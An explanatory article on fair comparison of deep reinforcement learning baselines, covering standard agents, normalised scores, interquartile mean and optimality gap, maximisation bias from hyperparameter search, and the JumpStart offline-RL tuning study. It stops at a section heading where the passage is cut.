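# Benchmarking standard deep reinforcement learning baselines under identical conditions

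## How reinforcement learning agents are trained, scored and compared

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Researchers who propose a new algorithm nearly always support it by showing that it scores higher than older algorithms such as DQN, PPO and SAC. The older algorithms in such a comparison are called baselines. The comparison shows how much the new algorithm adds, but only if both algorithms ran under identical conditions, which means the same tasks, amount of training, scoring rules and opportunity for tuning. Almost any new algorithm looks good next to a baseline that someone tuned carelessly, coded incorrectly or stopped too early.

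### One task from start to finish

A single task, Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It simulates a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The agent has to make the robot walk to the right. At every step the agent receives 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities. It responds with six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the hips, knees and ankles. Everything else in the simulation, including the robot's body, the floor and gravity, is the environment.

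After each step the environment also returns a reward, a single number. With the default weights it is

reward = 1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

A robot that moves at one metre per second with all six motors at full strength earns 1 + 1 − 0.006 = 1.994 for that step. A step lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time. One attempt, or episode, runs for at most 1,000 steps and stops early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian.

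The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and papers usually report its average as the score. Standing still for a whole episode yields about 1,000. Walking at three metres per second yields about 4,000, while lunging forward and falling within half a second yields perhaps 200. Agents do get stuck on the two lower-scoring behaviours. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) noted in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* that both look attractive early in training, before the robot can take a few steps without falling.

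During training, most agents maximise a discounted return, in which a reward *k* steps ahead counts for γᵏ times its value, with γ (the discount factor) a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Researchers then usually score the trained agent on the undiscounted sum of rewards, which is not the quantity it was trained to maximise. The size of the difference depends on γ.

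A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. For the walker, it is a neural network with 17 inputs, whose outputs set the six torques. A training run starts from random network weights. The agent acts, records what happened, adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to higher reward more likely, and repeats this until it reaches its step limit. The initial weights, the exploratory actions and the small nudge the walker gets at the start of each episode are all random. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different policies. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that even the same seed does not guarantee the same result, because graphics processors introduce randomness of their own.

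Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, network size and discount factor (γ), that a person or a search program chooses before training and the agent does not learn. One complete set of choices is a configuration. These choices can matter a great deal. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 was vital on a set of maze tasks where the reward comes only at the goal. This is plausible because a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value when γ is 0.99 and 61% when it is 0.999.

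The evaluation protocol is the set of rules for scoring agents. Agarwal and colleagues averaged each agent's return over 100 test episodes after training. Duan and colleagues averaged over every training episode, including the early failures. An agent that learns slowly but ends up walking well would score high under Agarwal's protocol and low under Duan's, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

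### The agents that recur

DQN, the deep Q-network, is the oldest of the standard deep agents. It estimates a Q-value for every action: the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. In the original version, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built for video games, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, apart from a share of random actions that falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. After each step the network shifts its estimate for the action it took towards

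target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

This target comes from the same network that is learning, so errors can compound. To counter this, DQN stores past steps in a replay memory and learns from random samples of them, which avoids training on runs of similar neighbouring frames. The 2015 version also computes the target from a frozen copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this stops the target from moving with every update.

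Rainbow (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) is DQN with six published extensions added at once. They include a correction for DQN's tendency to overestimate values and a replay memory that more often samples the steps with the largest prediction errors. After 7 million frames, Rainbow matched DQN's best result on the median game.

Neither agent can control the walker directly. As *Reward Machines* (2020) explains, a DQN network has one output per action, but a joint torque can take infinitely many values. Dividing each torque into ten levels would still give a million combinations for six joints. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) presents DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which instead uses an actor network to output the torques and a critic network to estimate their Q-value. Training adjusts the actor towards torques with higher estimated Q-values.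 TD3 reduces DDPG's overestimates by training two critics and using the lower estimate, and it updates the actor less often than the critics. SAC (soft actor-critic) also uses two critics, but its policy is random, and training includes a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps exploring.

All the agents so far are off-policy, meaning that they can learn from steps that an earlier version of the policy took. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are on-policy, so they collect fresh experience with the current policy, update it, and discard the data. TRPO takes the most promising update that keeps the new policy's action probabilities within a set distance of the old ones. PPO gets much the same effect with less computation by clipping the training objective, so that pushing an action's probability far from its old value brings no further gain.

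A different family learns offline, from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, with no chance to try anything out. The danger is that the critic assigns a high value to an action that the data never contain, and nothing ever corrects it. The simplest answer is behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards altogether and copies the recorded actions by ordinary supervised learning. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, give compact descriptions of the main alternatives:

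- BCQ considers only actions close to those in the dataset.
- CQL makes its value estimates deliberately pessimistic.
- IQL improves the policy without ever asking the critic about actions outside the data.
- ReBRAC takes TD3, adds a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, and includes several small design changes such as a deeper critic.

Apart from behaviour cloning, which is older, these algorithms date from 2013 to 2023. The scores in their original papers are out of date, but researchers still use the algorithms as baselines. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends to reasoning models, still gives DQN, PPO and SAC a central place, and Omi and colleagues recently compared all five offline methods on 114 datasets.

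### Atari games and MuJoCo control

Two families of tasks dominate the literature. One consists of games for the Atari 2600 home console, which researchers run through an emulator named the Arcade Learning Environment. Mnih and colleagues gave DQN only the screen images as input, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and stacked the last four frames so that motion was visible. The reward was the change in game score. During training they reduced every reward to +1, 0 or −1, which allowed them to use one learning rate for all the games but removed the difference between small and large rewards. The 2013 paper used seven games, the 2015 paper used 49, and Rainbow was tested on 57. A shorter version, Atari 100k, uses 26 games and allows only two to three hours of play on each.

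*Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on the set of 57 Atari games to 2020, so the set is no longer a test of what AI can do. Researchers still use it to measure agents' performance, but this takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of some fifty games, at the usual length of 200 million frames, take more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time.

The other family uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator that handles contact between bodies and the ground well. It includes the walker, a one-legged hopper, a swimmer, a two-dimensional running "half-cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The agent usually gets joint angles and velocities instead of pixels, so runs take far less compute than on Atari.

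### From many returns to one number

A return of 3,000 on the walker and 40 on some video game cannot go into one average. The normalised score puts them on a common scale:

normalised score = (agent's return − random return) / (reference return − random return)

Suppose the walker's return is 10 with random torques and 4,010 with a reference policy. An agent with a return of 3,010 then scores (3,010 − 10) / (4,010 − 10) = 0.75. Some papers multiply this score by 100.

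A score of 1 means that the agent matched the reference, but the choice of reference varies. On Atari, the reference is usually a human player. D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, sets an expert score for each environment. Omi and colleagues use the dataset's average return, so an agent that faithfully copies a mediocre demonstrator scores about 1 on their scale and well below 1 on D4RL's.

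On D4RL's medium-quality walker data, Tarasov and colleagues reported scores of 79.5 for CQL, 80.7 for IQL and 82.5 for ReBRAC on the 100-point scale. The standard deviations were all above 3, larger than any gap between the algorithms' scores. The team tuned IQL themselves but copied the CQL score from another paper, so the three scores did not come from one experiment.

With scores from several runs on each of several tasks, someone still has to boil them down. The plain mean is fragile. Agarwal and colleagues found two agents with normalised scores above 50 on the single game James Bond, enough to swamp dozens of ordinary results. The median of the task averages has the opposite fault, since an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without moving it. They recommended two other summaries. For *N* runs on each of *M* tasks, sort all *N* × *M* scores from lowest to highest. The interquartile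 mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half:

IQM = (2 / *NM*) × (sum of the sorted scores from position *NM*/4 + 1 to position 3*NM*/4)

The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, normally 1:

optimality gap = (1 / *NM*) × (sum of max(0, 1 − score) over all runs)

Higher is better for the IQM, lower for the gap. Here are two invented agents with two runs on each of four tasks.

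| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.90, 1.00 |
| Hopping | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Balancing | 0.00, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Swimming | 1.20, 8.10 | 1.10, 1.20 |
| Mean | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| IQM | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Optimality gap | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Agent A has the higher mean because of one unusually high-scoring run. The interquartile mean (IQM) excludes that run and the other extremes, and averages the remaining scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Agent B has a clearly higher IQM.

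The IQM can also hide failures. If agent B had scored zero on both balancing runs, its IQM would still be 0.90, because those runs fall in the discarded bottom quarter either way. Its optimality gap, however, would rise from 0.14 to 0.30. The optimality gap ignores everything above the target, which makes sense if the aim is to match the reference but much less sense otherwise.

### How comparison with baselines became the normal evidence

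Atari researchers had a shared set of games early on, but continuous control had nothing comparable, and Duan and colleagues argued in 2016 that this made progress hard to measure. They released 31 tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run, and tested eight algorithms on them, using the same five random seeds for each algorithm.

The ranking of the algorithms depended on the task. DDPG reached a higher average return than TRPO on the half-cheetah (2,149 versus 1,914) but a much lower one on the hopper (267 versus 1,183). Every algorithm did poorly on the hardest tasks, where the robot had to walk while finding its way through a maze or collecting food.

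The benchmark by Duan and colleagues was a large step forward, but its conditions were not identical. They searched over hyperparameters on two tasks in each category for nearly all the algorithms, but DDPG kept the values from its original paper and used a different network. The published table therefore doesn't show whether DDPG is bad at hopping or would have hopped quite well after the same search.

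Researchers then began to share agents as well as tasks. In May 2017, OpenAI (2017) began releasing OpenAI Baselines, its own implementations of standard algorithms, starting with DQN and three variants. Its stated aim was to ensure that apparent advances never came from "comparison with buggy or untuned versions of existing algorithms". This was a concern because six of ten popular reimplementations had turned out to contain bugs. Later suites, such as Tonic for continuous control, also provided implementations of standard algorithms.

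OpenAI's DQN differed slightly from the 2013 original. Its developers found that the schedule for random actions had a huge effect on performance, and they let the share of random actions fall to 1%, where the original had stopped at 10%. This was a sensible change that made DQN a stronger baseline, but it also meant that "we compared against DQN" did not fully describe an experiment. A library of sound code also cannot guarantee a fair comparison, because whoever runs the experiment still decides how long each agent trains and which scores count.

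## What a baseline score can and cannot show

Whoever runs a comparison decides how many configurations of the baseline to try. Suppose someone tries five configurations of SAC on the walker, keeps the best one and reports a return of 3,000. The result shows that SAC can reach 3,000 on this task, but a configuration nobody has tried might reach 5,000.

### Why a baseline score is a lower bound

Let S(h) be the expected score of configuration h, meaning its average over endlessly many training runs that differ only in their seeds. Some configuration has the highest expected score, S(best). A search tries a finite number of configurations and settles on one, which may or may not be the best, so

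S(chosen) ≤ S(best)

The difference between the two is the shortfall. It is never negative, and it is usually unknown, because nobody can search every configuration.

The usual argument for publishing the scores of standard agents is that they provide lower bounds on what the agents can achieve. *Tonic* (Pardo, 2020) presented a library of eight agents for continuous control and called benchmarks under identical conditions essential for "reliable lower bounds". Pardo ran the agents on up to 70 tasks with ten seeds each, always at the default settings, and granted that better hyperparameters could certainly be found. Six of the agents also existed in an older library, Spinning Up. Tonic's versions scored significantly higher on four of the five tasks used to compare the libraries, which Pardo attributed to details such as rescaling the observations. The older scores were still valid lower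 bounds, but not very tight ones.

A lower bound is good evidence that an algorithm can do something but poor evidence that it can't. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out that many papers need both kinds of evidence, because they claim that the baseline fails at something and that the new algorithm succeeds. One working configuration is enough to establish the success, but establishing the failure would require ruling out every configuration of the baseline.

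Their example is temporal-difference learning, the family of update rules that includes DQN's. On a seven-state problem known as Baird's counterexample, its value estimates can grow without limit. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether this still happens with momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over into the next. They could run many seeds at the common momentum value of 0.9 and see the estimates diverge every time, but they still wouldn't know what happens at 0.1 or 0.99. Testing many closely spaced values would give stronger evidence, but only a mathematical proof could settle the question. A fair experiment of this kind therefore takes more work on the baseline than on the new algorithm, yet in practice researchers tend to spend months on their own algorithm and much less time on the baseline.

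### What a measured gap consists of

A measured score is the algorithm's best expected score, minus the shortfall, plus noise from the particular seeds. Subtracting the baseline's score from the new method's gives

measured gap = true gap + (baseline's shortfall − new method's shortfall) + noise

Here the true gap is the difference in score between the two algorithms' best configurations. An invented example shows how much the measured gap can differ from it, even without noise.

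| | Baseline | New method | New method − baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected score | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Shortfall | 30 | 2 | −28 |
| Measured score | 70 | 93 | +23 |

The measured gap is −5 + (30 − 2) = +23, so a paper would report a 23-point gain for an algorithm that is 5 points worse.

To accept the new method as truly better, a reader has to believe that the baseline's shortfall exceeds the new method's by less than 23 points. The researchers can't prove this, but they can make it plausible by searching at least as hard for good settings for the baseline. They can also put the new method at a disadvantage, which Patterson and colleagues suggest when a fully fair experiment would take too many resources. For instance, they can give the new algorithm a smaller network. If it still wins, its advantage is probably larger than the measured one.

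They also show how much an untuned baseline can mislead. They imagined a new algorithm, "DeepQ", which was Q-learning with a neural network, and compared it with a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. DQN failed with its default settings, which came from a different environment, and DeepQ looked like a breakthrough. After a little retuning for Lunar Lander, DQN did very well, so the first comparison had mostly measured how poorly DQN's default settings suited the task.

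Patterson and colleagues reran the half-cheetah comparison of SAC and DDPG from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC, which did not give DDPG's exact hyperparameters. They used 30 runs per agent instead of the original five, and at first their average score for SAC was lower than the published one. They matched it only after adding 10,000 steps of random actions at the start of training, which some of the published code included but the paper did not mention. They then gave DDPG a tuned configuration from Spinning Up and a simpler kind of exploration noise. DDPG now scored far better than in the original paper, and when neither agent started with random actions, it was competitive with SAC and probably ahead. This suggests that much of SAC's published lead on the half-cheetah came from a poorly tuned baseline. The comparison covers only one task and two old algorithms, so it doesn't show that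 DDPG is the better choice in general.

### How a longer search raises the score

A difference in search effort alone can create a score gap between two copies of the same algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has only five configurations, with expected scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and that a search draws them at random with equal chances and, for now, measures every score exactly. One draw yields 60 on average. The better of two draws, with repeats allowed, averages 76, because it is 100 in nine of the 25 equally likely outcomes, 80 in seven, 60 in five, 40 in three and 20 in one.

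| Configurations drawn | Expected best score | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

If a team draws five configurations for its new algorithm and only one for an identical baseline, it should still expect a gain of about 32 points.

The general formula follows from one observation: the best of *n* scores is at most *v* exactly when all *n* scores are at most *v*. Let F(v) be the chance that a single random configuration scores *v* or less. For independent draws, the chance that the best of *n* scores is at most *v* is F(v) multiplied by itself *n* times, or F(v)ⁿ. Let G(v) be the chance that a single configuration scores strictly less than *v*. The best score then equals *v* with probability F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ, and

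expected best of *n* = sum over all scores *v* of v × [F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ]

In the example, the best of two draws is 100 with probability 1² − 0.8² = 0.36, which matches the nine cases out of 25.

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that researchers in language processing plot the expected best score against *n*, the number of configurations tried. The curve needs no extra training, since a random search already produces the scores. They drew 50 random configurations for each of two methods of classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected best score up to a tuning budget of about ten configurations, after which a convolutional neural network was ahead. The two methods would therefore rank differently in a paper that tried five configurations than in one that tried 50, and both rankings would be correct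 for their budgets.

The ranking also reverses if the five-configuration algorithm is compared with a rival that scores 70 at every setting. The rival leads by 70 to 60 with one draw and trails by 70 to 76 with two. Equal budgets don't make the shortfalls cancel, because the rival's shortfall is 0 in both cases while the five-configuration algorithm's is 40 with one draw and 24 with two. An equal-budget comparison shows which algorithm does better with a given amount of tuning. That is often what a user wants to know, but that algorithm may not be the one with the higher best score.

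*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) applies the same curves to agents that learn from recorded data. The budget is the number of trained policies a team can test in the real environment before choosing one. A team with an expensive machine may be able to test only one policy, while a published benchmark score may come from the best of dozens. The paper recommends checking whether a conclusion would hold under a different budget.

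A real search yields only a sample of scores, so F has to be estimated from that sample. Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that putting the sample into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. They derived an unbiased alternative, which averages the best score over every possible set of *n* different runs. If the five scores above were a sample from a much larger space, the estimate for two draws would rise from 76 to 80. The error matters most when *n* is close to the number of runs. In a simulation with 25 runs per model, the original estimate favoured the wrong model from *n* = 20 onwards.

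In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better than the unbiased one did. This hints that a small bias can be worth accepting if it makes the estimate less variable.

### Why the bound needs fresh runs

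Scores are noisy, so a search that keeps the highest score tends to keep a lucky one. Suppose that every configuration of an algorithm has an expected score of 60 and that each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of five measured scores will average 71.6, and the best of 100 will average 85.1. If each configuration's score is instead the mean of ten runs, these averages fall to 63.7 and 67.9, still above 60.

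Hyperparameter tuning can overstate the average performance of the best configuration, which Patterson and colleagues call maximisation bias. They simulated 1,000 experiments that tuned DQN's learning rate and two other hyperparameters on Mountain Car, a small task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. About 96% of the experiments overstated the best configuration's average performance.

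The winning score from a search is not a lower bound on S(best), the true average score of the algorithm's best configuration, because it can exceed that average by chance. To get a bound, researchers have to run the chosen configuration again with new seeds and report only those runs. Their average is an unbiased estimate of S(chosen), the chosen configuration's true average score, which cannot exceed S(best). A few new runs can still average too high by chance, so the cautious figure is the lower end of their confidence interval.

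Patterson and colleagues object that this procedure probably underestimates what the algorithm can do, because the search may have picked the wrong configuration. This is a problem when estimating S(best), but it doesn't invalidate a lower bound.

Unequal search can therefore widen a gap in two ways. If the new method gets 100 configurations and the baseline gets five, the new method will probably end up with a smaller shortfall, which is a real improvement in its score. If both sides also report their best search scores, luck raises the new method's score more, by about 13 points in the example above. Fresh runs remove the luck but leave the difference in shortfalls. Patterson and colleagues note that an overstated baseline also does harm, because researchers may drop a useful idea that fails to beat it.

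### The bound holds only for the tested conditions

S(h) depends on the task and the evaluation protocol as well as on the configuration. Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the top. Early versions had no short time limit, so an agent could spend a few thousand steps on its first episode. A later version ends each episode after at most 200 steps, so an agent that never reaches the top scores −200. With a limit of 10,000 steps, it would score −10,000. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm under both of these limits and one in between, and it looked better and more consistent under the shorter limits.

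The choice of tasks matters just as much. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, with five seeds per game, and found that the ranking could change dramatically between subsets. A score also depends on which policy the researchers keep from a run, because agents often get worse after improving. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two usual choices, the final policy and the best of those tested at intervals, on standard continuous-control tasks. Both could differ considerably from the best policy the agent had during training. A baseline score copied from another paper is therefore a usable bound only if the new experiment uses the same tasks, time limits and rule for choosing the policy.

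### Identical settings and identical opportunity to tune

A comparison may be unfair even when every algorithm has the same learning rate. Here are two invented algorithms at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 60 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 70 |

At a rate of 0.001, algorithm B scores 25 points higher than algorithm A. At 0.0001, A scores 50 points higher. If the researchers try all three rates for both algorithms and keep the best result for each, A wins by 5. No single rate is neutral, so identical settings can favour one algorithm. Identical opportunity means tuning each algorithm separately but to the same extent. This can reverse a ranking. Omi and colleagues found that IQL overtook BCQ on 49 shared datasets once they had tuned both.

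Patterson and colleagues ask for at least the same number of hyperparameter configurations per algorithm. If an algorithm with one hyperparameter is tested at six values, an algorithm with two might be tested at three values of one combined with two values of the other. If a search program picks the configurations, it should use the same number of rounds, training steps and seeds for each algorithm.

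No exact recipe exists for comparing an algorithm fairly with a baseline. Testing six values covers one hyperparameter quite well but two rather thinly. Researchers also know which ranges suit their own algorithm but have to guess for the baseline. Patterson and colleagues suggest choosing tasks on which the baseline's inventors have already reported good results and using the inventors' configuration there, since the inventors had every reason to tune their algorithm well.

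Identical settings make sense when testing one component, such as a new kind of replay memory for DQN, because the two versions should differ in nothing else. But the shared settings may favor the old component, since someone probably tuned them with it in place. If the new component adds its own hyperparameter and the researchers tune only that, the new version gets a search that plain DQN never had.

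### Random and oracle policies as reference points

Two algorithms can differ clearly even when both perform very badly or both are close to perfect. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend adding reference policies at both ends of the performance range. One of these researchers submitted a paper on an agent that played the card game hearts well against people and the best search program. A reviewer asked for a comparison with random play, and the comparison showed how strong the agent, the people and the search program all were.

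At the upper end, they suggest an oracle, a policy or method given an advantage the tested agents lack, such as hidden information or more computation per step. An oracle that plays perfectly also limits how much higher the baseline could have scored. If perfect play on a task yields 110 and the baseline scores 70, the shortfall is at most 40. In one of their examples, the shortest route through a maze takes 15 steps, for a discounted return of 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86. Their agent settled between 0.84 and 0.86, so better tuning could hardly have improved its final policy.

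For most tasks, nobody knows the optimal policy. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) address this by choosing a policy and its values first, then constructing a noisy control system for which that policy is optimal. They can generate families of such tasks by varying the system's parameters. But the tasks are artificial, so an agent that comes close to the optimum on them may still do badly on a humanoid task.

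Human scores on Atari are a weaker reference. People have to see the screen, react and move a joystick, and the agent doesn't. Patterson and colleagues argue that matching a human player is informative, but that a score many times higher may be partly due to the agent not having those limits.

### Whether benchmark scores are enough

Even a well-tuned comparison does not show why one algorithm scored higher. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Position* that benchmarking should never be the only evidence for an algorithmic idea. Of the 144 experimental papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, 91% included benchmark comparisons, but only 35% included experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works.

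Their other objection is that proper benchmarking takes too much computation. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small classic tasks, about 334,000 times per pairing, to learn the true spread of scores. They then simulated experiments of ordinary size by drawing from those runs. Highly cited papers have used between one and five seeds, but with equal weight on every task, the usual confidence intervals became trustworthy only at around 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Even then, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds per algorithm and task, which is at least 112,000 training runs in total.

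The researchers want more scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm behaves. In their main example, they studied exploration in a small grid of four rooms, with a nearby goal worth 5 and a more distant one worth 10. Some agents earned a bonus for actions they had rarely tried, while others started their episodes in rarely visited places. The researchers could calculate the correct value of every position, so they measured how far off each agent's estimates were across the whole grid. This revealed two things that a table of returns would not have shown. The exploring agents, especially those with varied starting places, improved their policy over more of the grid, but none of them came close to the correct values, which the researchers had not expected.

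Stable rankings are a weak defence of benchmarks in reinforcement learning. *Position* (2025), a different paper, which criticises the use of human exams to test AI, reports Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning by giving everyone the same target. It also reports evidence that models often keep their ranking when the test data change, but only if they all learned from the same data. Online reinforcement learning agents never learn from the same data, because each one generates its own by acting. DQN and Rainbow also swap places in the ranking between sets of games.

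Explanations need benchmarks too. An explanation of why a new algorithm beats DQN is worthless if the gap exists only because DQN scored lower than it should have, and a mechanism that works in a small four-room environment may not help on a humanoid task. The very large seed counts are also needed mainly when algorithms have similar scores. Jordan and colleagues found that algorithms with well-separated scores were easier to rank, and a user choosing between two nearly equal algorithms loses little by picking the wrong one. They still see a role for benchmarks, as a check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. Castro, who also prefers understanding to high scores, still considers Atari useful for studying how agents learn, even though performance gains there are increasingly hard to show.

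## How unequal tuning changes which algorithm wins

To learn how often unequal tuning reverses a ranking in practice, researchers have to tune many algorithms thoroughly on many tasks and then check what ranking a smaller search would have produced. Omi and colleagues did this in September 2026 for offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from fixed datasets. Their project, JumpStart, covers ten algorithms and 114 datasets, with up to about 200 configurations for each algorithm-dataset pair. They trained 162,864 policies, which took nearly a million GPU-hours.

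### How JumpStart searched for good configurations

Half of the datasets come from continuous-control tasks and half from Atari games. Behaviour cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC make up half of the algorithms. The other five are closer to imitation than to classical reinforcement learning:

- Filtered behaviour cloning copies only the recorded episodes whose return is above a chosen percentile.
- Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent steps and from a return that the user asks for.
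- ACT predicts short sequences of actions instead of one action at a time.
- VQ-BeT first learns a set of typical actions and then predicts which of them fits the situation.
- Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and turns it into a sequence of actions in many small steps.

All ten ran on the control datasets. Only the two kinds of behaviour cloning, BCQ, CQL and Decision Transformer ran on Atari.

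In each trial, the researchers trained one configuration and ran the resulting policy for 100 episodes in the simulator. They used two methods to choose configurations. One was random search, which draws every hyperparameter independently from a preset range. For IQL, the learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.00001 and 0.0001 was as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01. The discount factor ranged from 0.9 to 0.999 and the number of critics from one to four.

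The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits earlier trials into a better and a worse group and estimates how common each hyperparameter value is in each group. It then favours values that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. If the best trials so far had learning rates near 0.0003 while the others were scattered over the whole range, TPE would mostly try values near 0.0003. This usually finds good configurations sooner, but the trials are no longer independent, so the simple formula for the expected best of *n* draws doesn't apply.

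A search can also fail because its ranges are too narrow. Omi and colleagues checked for this by counting the trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range. If the best values lay outside the ranges, such trials would be more common among the top tenth than among all trials. For the median algorithm, their share was only 0.1 percentage points higher in the top tenth. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for CQL, so a wider search might have helped CQL a little.

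Tuning was still not quite equal. VQ-BeT had 12 hyperparameters and received about 155 trials per dataset, while ACT had six and received 190. ACT finished first overall on the control tasks. Nobody knows whether VQ-BeT would have caught up if it had received trials in proportion to its number of hyperparameters.

### Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings

To compare the ranking from a small search with the ranking from the full one, the researchers used Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of algorithms and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. Without ties,

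τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have a τ of −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Suppose one study ranks four algorithms A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs, four keep their order and two switch, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

Tau weights a swap at the top of the table the same as one at the bottom. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, and if only the first two trade places, τ = (44 − 1) / 45 = 0.96. The winner can therefore change even when tau is very high.

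### What tuning did to the scores and the order

The best-known result from JumpStart compares algorithms before and after tuning on 49 control datasets. For the scores before tuning, Omi and colleagues ran the original code for BCQ, CQL, Decision Transformer, IQL and ReBRAC with three seeds each. They used the recommended hyperparameters or, for new datasets, those published for the most similar one. BCQ was ahead of IQL before tuning, but IQL was ahead on both the IQM and the optimality gap afterward.

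This comparison changes the code as well as the tuning. The "before" scores come from the official repositories, while the tuned versions of these algorithms run on the d3rlpy library, so some of the reversal could come from differences in the code. Omi and colleagues investigated CQL, which came last on the control tasks, and found that its original code with published settings performed about as well as their tuned version. A coding mistake therefore probably does not explain CQL's poor result. A clean test of the IQL and BCQ reversal would also tune the official code for both algorithms.

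Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of configuration. They ran six algorithms from d3rlpy on 25 environments, using the same code with the library's default settings and with tuned ones. Tuning raised the IQM from 0.47 to 0.93 and reduced the optimality gap from 0.55 to 0.27. A new method that scored an IQM of 0.80 on these tasks would beat the default baselines by a wide margin but do worse than the tuned ones.

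The tuned figure is the average of the best quarter of trials, so it may partly reflect luck. To check this, the researchers retrained the 95th-percentile configuration from each search with five seeds. On the control tasks, the IQM and optimality gap were nearly the same as before. The two rankings agreed with a tau of 0.94 for the IQM and 0.83 for the optimality gap.

The amount of tuning needed depends on whether the goal is a good policy or a reliable ranking of algorithms. In continuous control, most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking kept changing after that. On Atari, the ranking was nearly final within 10 to 25 trials, though the best scores kept rising.

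The final scores suggest why. On the MuJoCo datasets, the IQMs of seven of the ten algorithms lie between 1.017 and 1.035, so an improvement of one or two hundredths can move an algorithm several places. The Atari comparison has only five algorithms, and one of them is hopelessly behind:

| Atari, after tuning | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 0.986 | 0.184 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.953 | 0.200 |
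| CQL | 0.911 | 0.230 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.840 | 0.249 |
| BCQ | 0.052 | 0.825 |

BCQ ranks last, which alone determines the order of four of the ten pairs. The reference ranking comes from the full search, so a partial search must agree with it perfectly once it includes every trial. The curves therefore can't show whether another few hundred trials would have changed the order again.

Rankings don't always depend on the tuning budget. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, a November 2026 study of online agents, compares variants of SAC and related methods on 14 tasks and plots the expected best score against the number of configurations sampled. On the continuous tasks, SAC-λ-R leads at every budget and its relative SAC-λ is always second. On the discrete tasks, most of the SAC variants overlap almost completely, and PQN, a relative of DQN without replay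 memory, gains the most from extra configurations. A large lead can therefore survive unequal tuning, but a small one may be a result of it.

### The rise of behaviour cloning

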